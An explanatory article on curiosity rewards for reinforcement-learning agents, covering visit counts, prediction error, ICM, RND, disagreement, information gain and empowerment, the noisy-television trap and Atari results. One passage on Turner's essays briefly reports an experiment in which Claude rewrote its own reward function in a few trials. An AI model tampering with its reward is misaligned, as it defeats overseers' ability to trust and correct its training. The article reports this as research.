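# Curiosity drives in reinforcement-learning agents: how they are built or learned, and whether they last in new environments without reward

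## What a curiosity drive is and where it can sit in an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program isn't shown the correct action. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought high scores. It only finds out about the options it tries, so if it always repeats the best action it knows, it may never discover a better one, but it gives up some of the score it could have had if it keeps trying new things. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation dilemma, and "curiosity" in artificial agents is a loose name for several ways of handling it.

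Some designers give the agent extra reward for encountering something new. Others reward only the task, and the agent learns to explore because exploring helps it do the task. For any agent that behaves curiously, we can ask whether its curiosity was designed or emerged from training on something else, and whether it lasts when the agent moves to an unfamiliar environment and no longer receives reward. Both questions are hard to answer when "curiosity" can refer to three different things, each in a different part of the system.

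### The parts of the system

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and acts, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The task reward, which researchers call extrinsic reward, is the score the designer gives for doing the task, such as points in a game. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one attempt at a maze. A lifetime is all the episodes over which one agent learns or adapts.

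The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In most current systems a neural network computes this function, so the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) determine how the agent behaves. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise its return, which is usually a discounted sum of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. Exploring tends to reduce reward now and increase it later, so an agent with γ close to 0 has almost no reason to explore.

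Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the return the agent can expect from a given state onwards. A corridor that gives no reward can have a high value because it leads to the exit.

During training, the algorithm uses rewards to update the agent's weights. Developers commonly then stop the updates and deploy the agent with a frozen policy. A frozen policy still reacts to what it observes, and it can adapt within an episode if the network has memory, but rewards no longer change its weights.

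### Three things that go by the name of curiosity

A curiosity reward is an extra amount, added to the task reward during training, that the agent receives for meeting something new, surprising or learnable. The training algorithm maximises the sum of the two. Software that runs alongside the policy computes the curiosity reward, for example by counting how often the agent has visited each state. Unlike a typical task reward, it shrinks with repetition, so the hundredth visit to a room earns a smaller reward than the first.

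A curiosity drive is a trained policy's disposition to explore unfamiliar places. The disposition is stored in the policy's weights, and it may come from training with a curiosity reward or with an ordinary task reward in environments where exploring earned reward. To seek novelty itself, the agent needs some record of where it has been. A policy that receives only the current observation and has no memory cannot distinguish a room it has visited from an identical one it has not. It might still head for closed doors because they hid new rooms in training, but this is a learned habit of approaching doors rather than a search for novelty.

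The remaining candidate is a calculation, made at the moment of decision, that information will be useful. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much an agent's expected result improves if it learns something before it decides. To compute this, the agent finds the expected result of the best action for each possible answer to its question, then averages these results, weighted by the probability of each answer. It then subtracts the expected result of the best action it would choose without knowing the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard this calculation as the useful part of what curiosity does in people (*Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

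Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that some discoveries come from investigating things for no reason. Someone might dig up an odd-looking patch of soil and find treasure, even though no calculation would have recommended digging. They reply that an agent can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It can then always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured ground only when doing so takes little effort. This reply seems right for an agent that can form such generalisations and reason from them. It helps less with a small network trained to run through mazes, where any sense of what is worth investigating will probably be a learned reflex, and any such calculation took place during training.

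### Why the curiosity reward is not automatically the agent's goal

An agent trained on a novelty bonus may not want novelty or the bonus. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an agent with a reward does not necessarily make it want that reward. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot drops rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens whatever in the network recognises rubbish, grasps it and carries it to the bin. This process doesn't require the network to represent the button, let alone aim to have somebody press it.

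Turner also points out that if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal happens to be the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects exactly as strongly as for earning reward. The same holds for curiosity. If an agent gets a bonus for entering unseen rooms, and every unseen room is behind a closed door, a policy that keeps track of which rooms are new will collect the bonus, but so will a policy that simply opens doors. Training scores can't be used to distinguish the two policies, but a test in a building where some closed doors lead back to rooms the agent has already visited can.

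Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not have the agent learn a model of its environment. But a network trained this way may still come to plan internally, and what it would plan for is an open question. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. He still expects that models will not start pursuing reward spontaneously, and cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence about tampering but not much evidence about subtler reward-seeking, and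 Turner grants that nobody can yet test reliably why a model took an action, because different motives can produce identical behaviour.

An agent may come to pursue its curiosity reward, but we can't determine its goal from the reward function alone.

The difference between reward and goal becomes concrete when training ends. The visit counter, or whatever else produced the bonus, was part of the training setup. Once the weights stop changing, the bonus can no longer affect the policy, and developers normally have no reason to keep computing it. Any curiosity that remains must come from the policy. In the comments on Turner's later essay, one commenter makes the more general point that a deployed system will presumably have no reward signal at all, and another replies that continual learning could change that. This exception matters for tests of persistence, because if an agent keeps learning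 in use and its designers leave the bonus running, curious behaviour a year later may show only that the bonus still works.

### Behaving curiously, having a drive, and caring about discovery

Even a trained agent that plainly does explore, with no bonus in sight, leaves its motives open. Soares, in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, complains that people run together:

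- curiosity as a set of behaviours that are useful, in certain contexts, for figuring out the world;
- curiosity as a drive, which evolution used to get adaptive behaviour out of humans;
- curiosity as something people care about for its own sake.

Soares accepts that a capable AI will have to notice its surprises and work on them until it understands them, but he denies that this implies anything about what the AI will care about. He is responding to an argument he often hears from economists and technologists, that an AI must be curious in order to learn and will therefore value curiosity as humans do. He suspects that this conclusion is false. He compares curiosity to survival. A robot that fetches coffee has to stay in one piece to do it, but it doesn't need to fear death. It can work out that it won't deliver the coffee if a truck hits it, and reject plans that involve walking in front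 of trucks.

An agent that pursues discovery even when it serves no other goal has discovery as a terminal goal. If it seeks information only because the information helps with another goal, its exploration is instrumental. Knowing that an agent has a curiosity drive does not tell us which of these applies. The function of hunger is to get nutrients into an animal, but a hungry animal may simply aim to eat a particular fruit, without having "consume nutrients" as a goal. Similarly, a policy could be strongly drawn to unopened boxes without representing knowledge as worth having.

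In humans these layers occur together. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people feel an impulse to investigate, enjoy following it, and approve of themselves for enjoying it, and that these are separate pieces of machinery. An artificial agent could have any one of them without the rest. A commenter on Soares's post describes the extreme case, an agent that has learned to act optimally under uncertainty. It looks curious to a casual observer but places no intrinsic value on information, so it will sometimes not investigate where the observer expects it to, because the information would not be worth gathering.

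Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They think a superintelligence is more likely to end up relying on pure calculation. Others expect capable agents to keep curiosity drives by default. Resolving this dispute requires evidence about actual agents.

### A worked example: two levers

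A problem small enough to solve by hand shows the difference between instrumental exploration and a taste for discovery. An agent has n pulls left on two levers, and its goal is to maximize its total reward. The known lever gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The unknown lever either always gives 1 (probability 0.3) or always gives 0 (probability 0.7), and one pull reveals which.

If it stays with the known lever, it collects 0.5n. If it tries the unknown lever first, then with probability 0.3 it has found the better lever and collects n. With probability 0.7 it gets nothing on that pull, goes back, and collects 0.5(n − 1). The expected total is

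0.3n + 0.7 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.65n − 0.35.

| Pulls left | Stay with the known lever | Try the unknown lever first | Gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.90 | +0.40 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | +1.15 |

Trying the unknown lever is worthwhile when at least three pulls remain. The test pull earns 0.3 on average, 0.2 less than the known lever's 0.5. But with probability 0.3 the agent finds that it can switch to a lever that yields 0.5 more, which adds an average of 0.15 for each later pull. With n pulls left, including the test, the expected gain is therefore 0.15(n − 1) − 0.2. On the last pull, the agent cannot use what it learns, so trying the unknown lever loses 0.2 on average.

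The information is worthless here because it comes too late to use. Learning the unknown lever's kind before the last pull would be worth 0.15, because the agent could still act on it.

A curiosity reward of size b for the first pull of the unknown lever can change when the agent tries it. With b = 0.1, an agent that maximises the sum of task and curiosity rewards tries the lever with two pulls left, which is slightly too early for the task, but does not try it on the last pull. If b is above 0.2, it tries the lever even on the last pull. An agent without the curiosity reward makes the same choice if it has a terminal goal of finding out about the lever and gives that goal a weight above 0.2.

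A wasted last pull does not prove that the agent has such a goal, because there are simpler explanations. An agent that trained only on episodes of ten pulls may have learned the rule "try the unfamiliar lever first", which was correct every time, and may still apply it in an episode of one pull. An agent that cannot count its pulls will make the same mistake. The pull may also be a sensible choice if the same levers come back in the next episode and the agent remembers what it found. In that case, n should count the pulls left in the agent's lifetime, and the last pull of an episode can be a very good time to experiment.

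## Choosing what counts as new: the main curiosity rewards

In the lever problem, the bonus b went to the first pull of the unknown lever, and it was obvious which lever was unknown. Usually a designer has to write a formula that scores how new or informative each experience is. Different formulas lead the agent to different places, and some keep it in front of random noise for as long as training runs.

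We can compare these rewards in a small room with a switch on one wall and a screen on the opposite wall. Pressing the switch lights a lamp for one step; otherwise the lamp stays dark. The screen shows a new fair coin flip at every step, whatever the agent does. The agent can learn that pressing the switch lights the lamp and that the coin comes up heads half the time. After that there is nothing left to learn, so a good curiosity reward should fade at both walls.

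A lit lamp or heads counts as 1, and a dark lamp or tails counts as 0. If the agent has tried something n times and got a 1 on k of them, it estimates the probability of a 1 on the next try as (k + ½)/(n + 1). This estimate starts at ½ and approaches the observed frequency as n grows. It is the two-outcome case of the estimate used by the agents in *Merits of Curiosity*, a 2025 simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues.

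### Schmidhuber's two proposals: error and progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two curiosity rewards in 1991. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, rewarded an agent for making wrong predictions. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. At each step the program compares the prediction with what happened, rewards the agent according to the error, and trains the world model on the new observation. Predictions improve with practice, so the reward dries up and the agent moves on to something it predicts badly. In the squared-error form that later papers use, with x̂′ for the predicted observation and x′ for the actual one, the reward is

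r = ‖x̂′ − x′‖².

At the switch, the squared error is 0.25 on the first press, 0.0625 on the second and 0.002 on the eleventh, and it keeps falling towards 0. At the screen, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever side comes up, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many flips the agent has seen. An agent that maximises this reward therefore ends up watching the coin.

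Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that in a partly random environment, the agent will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, even though its model cannot improve there. Researchers now call this the noisy television problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent sits in front of a television showing static.

His remedy was to reward improvement instead of error. A second module estimates how wrong the world model will be in the current situation. The program records this estimate, trains on the new observation, and computes the estimate again. The reward is the difference,

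r = e(before) − e(after),

and the agent maximises the discounted sum of such differences. This is learning progress. The first press of the switch cuts the expected error from 0.25 to 0.0625 and earns 0.1875, while the eleventh earns about 0.0003. At the screen, once the agent's estimate has settled at 0.5, the error is 0.25 before and after every flip and the reward is 0. Before that the reward can even be negative. After a single flip the agent predicts 0.75 or 0.25, and its expected error on the next one rises to 0.3125.

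The same paper contains a variant that tracks the prediction itself. A network learns the average change that training makes to the model's output in each situation, and the reward is the size of that average. When the agent watches a coin being flipped, heads pushes the prediction up and tails pushes it down, so the changes cancel. If the reward were the average size of the changes instead, coin flips would keep earning reward for as long as they moved the prediction at all.

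Schmidhuber tested the idea in a simulated world of 100 states that was partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. Random movement is a weak baseline, and the test didn't include his earlier error-based reward.

Learning progress handles the coin properly, but it is hard to measure in a large network. "Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction", the 2017 paper that introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (described below), reported no known computationally feasible way to measure it. Much of the later work is a search for a reward that needs less computation and also fades at the coin.

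### Counting visits

A visit counter needs no predictions. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, including the present one, the reward is

r = β/√N(s),

where β sets the size of the bonus. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, mention this form and the steeper 1/N, and credit both to earlier work by Bellemare, Ostrovski and others. With β = 1, the eleventh sight of the lit lamp earns 0.30. If the screen has shown five heads and five tails, the next flip shows one of the faces for the sixth time and earns 0.41. Both amounts shrink towards 0. A tally takes no account of whether the agent could have predicted what it saw, so the coin's randomness is harmless.

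Gruaz and colleagues use a version based on frequency. If p(s) is the share of the agent's time spent in state s, the reward is −log p(s). The β/√N reward shrinks as visits accumulate, so an agent trained on it eventually has no incentive to move, but the frequency-based reward never dies out. An agent that divides its time evenly among 100 states receives log 100, about 4.6, at every step for as long as it keeps cycling through them. Gruaz and colleagues show that when the agent hardly discounts the future, the best policy under this reward is to spread its visits as evenly as possible.

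Counting works poorly when the agent sees images, because hardly any two frames of a video game are identical, so nearly every state has a count of 1. Pseudo-counts partly fix this. A statistical model estimates how likely each image is given the earlier ones, and the program converts changes in that estimate into a count. A new image that resembles earlier ones therefore starts with a count above zero.

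### Prediction error in a learned feature space

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, kept Schmidhuber's error reward and changed what the agent has to predict. Their example is an agent looking at leaves in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the error in predicting pixels stays high, yet the leaves make no difference to the agent. They wanted a description of the scene that leaves them out. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) computes the reward in four steps:

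1. An encoder network turns the observations before and after the action into short lists of numbers, the features φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model guesses from the two sets of features which action the agent took. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve the guess.
3. A forward model predicts the new features from the old ones and the action, giving φ̂(s′).
4. The reward is r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where η is a scaling factor.

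The encoder learns to keep whatever helps identify the action. In the room, the lamp shows whether the agent pressed or waited, so the features should include it. The coin carries no information about the action, so training does not push the encoder to represent it. If the encoder drops the coin, the reward falls to 0 at both walls.

This fails if the agent has a remote control and the screen flips its coin only when the agent presses a button. A change in the picture is then evidence of the agent's action, so training encourages the encoder to represent the screen, and the result of each flip is still random. Pathak and two colleagues acknowledged in a later paper that inverse-model features fail when the agent itself causes the noise.

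The learned features may also leave out too much. A car driven by somebody else can run the agent over, but information about the car may do little to help the inverse model infer the agent's own actions. ICM's features are meant to include such things, but nothing in the training guarantees that they will.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues changed the prediction problem more radically. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The reward is the remaining error,

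r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor does well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error is a rough measure of novelty. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the predictor trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a prediction can fail: too little experience, a random answer, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that doesn't find the best fit. Only lack of experience indicates novelty. RND avoids errors from randomness because the target network always gives the same output for the same picture. It also avoids the capacity problem, since the designer can choose a target that the predictor is able to represent. In the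 room, the predictor only has to reproduce the target's output for the face on the screen, not guess which face comes next. Once it has learned to do this for both faces, the reward goes to 0.

RND has its own faults. The target's weights cannot adapt to the scale of the input, so observations have to be rescaled first. Otherwise, the target's output may carry very little information about them. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) names two serious drawbacks: the method depends on initialising the random network properly, and the reward fades over time because the predictor generalises too well. The fading is a problem if it happens before the agent has seen everything. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in the bonus by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the reward converges.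 The analysis treats the distributions for different states as independent, which the authors concede may not hold for similar states.

### Disagreement and information gain

An agent can be uncertain how a coin will land without expecting to learn anything from more flips. Two measures are meant to reward only the uncertainty that more data would remove.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train several forward models, five in their experiments. Each starts from different weights and trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience, drawn with replacement. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

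r = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²,

where f̄ is the mean prediction. In unexplored places the models extrapolate differently and disagree. At the switch they all learn that the lamp comes on. At the screen they all learn to predict 0.5, so although each remains wrong by 0.5 on every flip, they are wrong together. If each model simply averages the n flips in its sample, the variance is about 0.25/n, or 0.0025 after 100 flips. The argument also covers things that aren't random but are too hard to predict. Their example is a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys, which could occupy an error-maximising agent for ever.

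The program can compute this reward for an action the agent hasn't taken yet, because the formula doesn't contain the next observation. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) builds on this by computing disagreement inside a learned world model, so the agent can train its exploration policy on imagined sequences of events.

Information gain measures directly how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Gruaz and colleagues trace it to several sources, including work by Storck and others from 1995. They let P̂ be the agent's estimated probabilities for the next state and define

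r = KL(P̂ before ‖ P̂ after) = Σ P̂ before × log(P̂ before / P̂ after),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 when they are identical. The first press and the first flip both earn 0.21 bits, because each moves an estimate from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25. On the eleventh try, after five heads and five tails, the coin still earns about 0.005 bits, against 0.00025 at the switch. So information gain does vanish at the coin, but it takes longer, because it takes more tries to pin down a probability of one half than to become sure of something that always happens.

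### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards control over what happens next. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, cite Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in 2005. The empowerment of a state s is

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)],

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the available actions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information, which here means how much the choice of action determines about the next state. To compute it, the program takes the transition probabilities for each action and searches for the mix of actions that gives the largest value.

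At the switch, pressing and waiting lead to different results, so the agent has 1 bit of control. At the screen, nothing the agent does affects the coin, so empowerment is 0. This makes empowerment immune to the noisy television, but it does little to lead the agent toward what it doesn't know. If the agent uses its own estimates of the probabilities, actions it has never tried all look the same, and empowerment starts at 0 at the switch too. It rises to 0.19 bits after one try each of pressing and waiting, and to 0.73 after ten of each. The other rewards tend to be high where the agent knows little, but empowerment grows with knowledge, so an agent that follows it may never touch the switch.

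### A screen that never repeats

If the screen instead shows a different picture at every step, each unrelated to the last, the agent still has nothing to learn, but more of the measures fail.

| Reward | Switch | Coin screen | Screen that never repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, β/√N | Fades | Fades | Stays at β |
| Error in predicting raw pictures | Fades | Stays at 0.25 | Stays high |
| ICM | Fades | Fades if the agent has no remote control | The same |
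| RND | Fades | Fades | Fades only if the predictor generalises |
| Disagreement | Fades | Fades | Fades once all models predict the average picture |
| Information gain | Fades | Fades slowly | Depends on the agent's model |
| Learning progress | Fades | Settles at 0 | Settles at 0 if measured over many pictures |
| Empowerment | Rises to 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

Visit counts fail completely when pictures never repeat, since each picture has a count of 1. Pseudo-counts help to the extent that the pictures look alike. RND is similarly limited. Its target is still deterministic, but the predictor has never trained on the current picture, so the error comes from lack of experience, which is what RND is supposed to detect. Grey static may soon become easy for the predictor, but an endless slideshow of unrelated photographs probably won't.

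Information gain depends on how the agent divides up the world. An agent with a table of states treats each picture as a new place where it doesn't know what any action does, so every step away from one updates its model. If the model instead groups all the pictures as one place, the agent soon learns that the next picture is unpredictable, and the updates stop. Learning progress can also mislead if the program measures improvement on the picture it has just trained on, because a network that memorises pictures will appear to make progress forever.

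### The noisy television in a maze

For a long time this was a thought experiment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error in dozens of games without seeing the effect, so they built an environment to produce it. This was a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a task reward of 1 in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never reached the goal in any trial, but with a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

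The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two curiosity rewards, one using ICM's inverse-model features and the other a fixed random encoder. The television drastically slowed learning with both, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training.

The experiment confirmed that agents rewarded for prediction error can fall into the trap, and that inverse-model features don't prevent this when the agent holds the remote. It is weaker evidence of how serious the problem is elsewhere, because it used a single maze designed to show the effect. The same authors note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the scene can make events just as unpredictable to the agent, even if the environment isn't truly random.

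### How novelty, information gain and empowerment compare

More recent simulations put several rewards into the same environments. Gruaz and colleagues generated mazes of 100 states, most of them with four rooms of 16 states joined by corridors. They made five types:

- neutral mazes, with ordinary rooms;
- sink mazes, where 50 extra one-way connections lead into one room;
- source mazes, where 50 extra one-way connections lead out of one room;
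- stochastic mazes, where actions in one room move the agent to a random neighbouring state;
- mixed mazes, with one room of each kind.

Agents ran for 2,000 steps in 50 mazes of each type, with no task reward. They learned a table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The researchers compared six rewards, including frequency-based novelty, information gain, empowerment computed from the agent's own estimates, and surprise, −log P̂(s′ | s, a), a probabilistic form of prediction error. They measured how many states each agent missed, how accurate its table was, and how evenly it spread its visits.

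Novelty generally led agents to visit states most evenly. Information gain and surprise usually found states fastest and produced the best tables, because they lead the agent to try every action it hasn't tried. In sink mazes this slows discovery, since so many untried actions lead back to the same room, and novelty found states fastest there. Surprise again had trouble with randomness. After enough learning, its agents spent much of their time in the stochastic room. Empowerment did badly everywhere, and its agents stayed in the parts they already knew.

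Changing the maze's layout could reverse the ranking of the rewards. In another set of mazes, the team arranged 96 states in layouts that ranged from a line to a branching tree. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovery and model accuracy in the line but among the worst in the tree, where agents rewarded for novelty sometimes headed for a rarely visited state and missed side branches. A result from a single maze is therefore weak evidence for any of these rewards.

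The team also tried a weighted sum, α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty, in 135 kinds of maze. With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the sum was nearly always about as good as the best single reward on all three measures. These agents had three advantages that an agent learning from images lacks: perfect memory, a table of only 100 states, and randomness in action choice that was tuned separately for each combination of reward, measure and maze type.

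Mantiuk and colleagues tested what happens when the agent has to learn its own description of the world. Their grid contained lava, which ended the episode, and ice, on which the agent slid unpredictably. One agent used a table of positions and directions and ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds. When rewarded for information gain, it explored most thoroughly but often died, because it kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. It probably returned partly because information gain lasts longer where outcomes are random, as in the coin example. When rewarded for empowerment, the agent survived by staying at the start. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death, because the agent explored most of the grid but avoided places once it learned that it couldn't control what happened there.

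The other agent was DreamerV3, which learns a compressed model of the world from pixels. It ran for a million steps, and here the combination had a smaller advantage. Novelty did surprisingly badly because the program counted visits in the compressed description, which kept changing as the model learned. Familiar places therefore kept registering as new, and the agent had little incentive to explore.

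Agents rewarded for information gain also got stuck, watching walls that moved at random. The authors conclude that in practice this reward doesn't separate uncertainty the agent can reduce from uncertainty it can't. Their formula for DreamerV3 suggests a more specific reason, which is that it compares the model's belief about the current state before and after the new observation, and doesn't measure how much the model itself has changed. At the coin screen, the belief goes from one half to near certainty on every flip, so the reward stays at 1 bit per flip. Information gain computed in a table fades, but this version doesn't, so it behaves like surprise.

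In a further experiment, DreamerV3 agents trained on curiosity rewards alone and were then tested in new layouts with only task reward. Novelty and information gain prepared agents better for predictable environments, and empowerment prepared them better for random ones. Because the test included task reward, the results show how useful the earlier exploration was, but not whether the agents remained curious.

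### Choosing by environment

Visit counts are the obvious choice for a small, predictable environment whose states the program can tell apart, because they need no extra network and the designer can see exactly why the agent went where it did. They also suit environments where many actions send the agent back to the same place, as in a game that restarts after every death. Information gain is better when there are many branches and each action has to be tried at least once.

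RND is the simplest option for images, provided that the environment doesn't keep producing unfamiliar ones. ICM suits scenes full of movement that the agent cannot influence, such as leaves or passing clouds, but it is a poor choice if the agent can start the noise itself. In that case, the argument for disagreement is stronger than for the other rewards, though it requires training several models. Learning progress would in principle work as well if it could be measured reliably.

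Empowerment is a poor choice as the only reward in an unfamiliar environment. It is more useful as an additional reward where random outcomes are dangerous, though the evidence for this comes from small grid worlds. When the designer knows little about the environment in advance, current evidence suggests that a mixture of novelty and information gain is the safest choice.

The choice of reward also depends on whether the environment will change. Once an agent has learned all the transition probabilities, information gain is 0 everywhere, and in simulations by Gruaz and colleagues, agents seeking it drifted towards choosing actions at random. Agents seeking frequency-based novelty kept moving around the maze. When the researchers added a task reward after 2,000 steps without signalling this to the agents, the novelty-seeking agents found it sooner than those seeking any other single curiosity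 reward.

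## Training with a curiosity reward and seeing when it goes wrong

After choosing a formula for novelty, a designer must still decide how much to weight the curiosity reward relative to the task reward, what happens to the curiosity reward when an episode ends, and how the agent estimates that reward's future value. With poor settings, the agent may stop exploring too early or never finish its task.

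### Combining the two rewards

At each step t, the training algorithm adds the rewards,

r(t) = e(t) + β i(t),

where e is the task reward, i is the curiosity reward and β is a weight. Researchers mostly set β by trial. *TopoExplore* (2026), a paper on exploration in hard Atari games, tried 0.05 and 0.5 for an agent using random network distillation (RND) and kept 0.05. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues used 0.01 without tuning it in five Atari games where task rewards are rare. They report that curiosity improved the score in four of the five, but they don't consider the differences large, and they suspect the untuned weight.

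The weight on a curiosity reward means little unless the reward has a stable scale. Prediction errors can be far larger in one game than in another, and they shrink as training goes on, so Burda and colleagues divide the RND reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the curiosity returns. They also have a random agent play briefly before training, use its observations to centre and rescale each network input, and clip the results to between −5 and 5.

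The next decision is whether the curiosity return continues after "game over". An episodic return stops there, so an agent that dies loses all its future curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her curiosity return ends with the game, she may be too cautious to try, even though the only real penalty for failing is the tedium of replaying the opening. They therefore let the curiosity return continue into the next episode. They end the task return at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect some reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

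The agent now has two returns that follow different rules, and it needs an estimate of their sum. Returns add up, so the network can learn a separate value for each reward:

V = V(task) + V(curiosity).

Estimating the task and curiosity returns separately brought no benefit when both were episodic, which surprised the researchers. Separate estimates do let each reward have its own end-of-episode rule and discount. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, raising the task discount from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, because rewards there are hundreds of steps apart. Raising the curiosity discount to 0.999 as well made the score worse.

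### What curiosity alone achieved in 54 environments

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues mostly left out the task reward. They trained agents on prediction error alone in 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two three-dimensional mazes. They recorded the game scores but didn't train on them.

They also hid the ends of episodes from the agents, because that signal can reveal the task. In the game Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score. An agent that loses its future reward at death might therefore play well just by avoiding death. Without the signal, death only returns the agent to the start of the game.

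The agents still learned to play many of the games. With features from an inverse model, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), they scored higher than a randomly acting agent in about three quarters of the Atari games (the paper gives both 75% and 71%). The share was slightly lower with features from a fixed random network. Rewarding agents for error in predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A four-legged robot developed something like a walk, and another agent learned to keep two balls bouncing.

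Random play is a weak baseline, but some of the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score. In Breakout, for example, the player earns points by bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the curiosity reward favours hitting more of them. Losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often reward good play with new things to see.

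A curious agent seeks novelty even when doing so doesn't earn points. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, some curious agents did worse than random play. In ordinary Pong, the games grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of bounces. In the two-player version, curious agents controlled both paddles, and the rallies became so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

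Curiosity can also line up with useful behaviour outside games. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a plain simulated room with one object, which it could push only when the object was in view and close by. One network, an inverse model like ICM's, learned to infer the agent's actions. A second network predicted the first one's errors, and the agent favoured actions with a high predicted error. It first learned the effects of its own movements. Once these were predictable, it turned to the object and was eventually able to push it 59% of the time, against 0.4% for a random agent. With two objects, it learned to gather both, but only if the second network predicted errors 40 steps ahead instead of 20. This is impressive for an agent with no task, but the setting was favourable because the objects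 were the main things in the room that stayed hard to predict.

### Montezuma's Revenge, then and now

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and opening doors. The first level has 24 rooms. A random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million steps. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues reached 15 rooms with a pseudo-count reward, and for two years nobody did much better.

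In 2018, Burda and colleagues reported that agents trained with random network distillation (RND) reached a mean score of 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward. Their best agent often found 22 rooms, and in one long run an agent visited all 24 and completed the level once. Even without the task reward, RND agents consistently found more than half the rooms. An otherwise identical agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400. It kept going back and forth across a doorway where the game's random repetition of actions made the next room unpredictable, a naturally occurring case of the noisy-television problem.

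RND helped much less in other games. It found no positive reward in Pitfall!, and in Private Eye it scored 8,666, compared with a human average of 69,571. It also rarely solved the hardest part of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where the last room is behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the agent has to save two keys by passing up the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. The curiosity reward for saving the keys was too small to make up for that lost reward.

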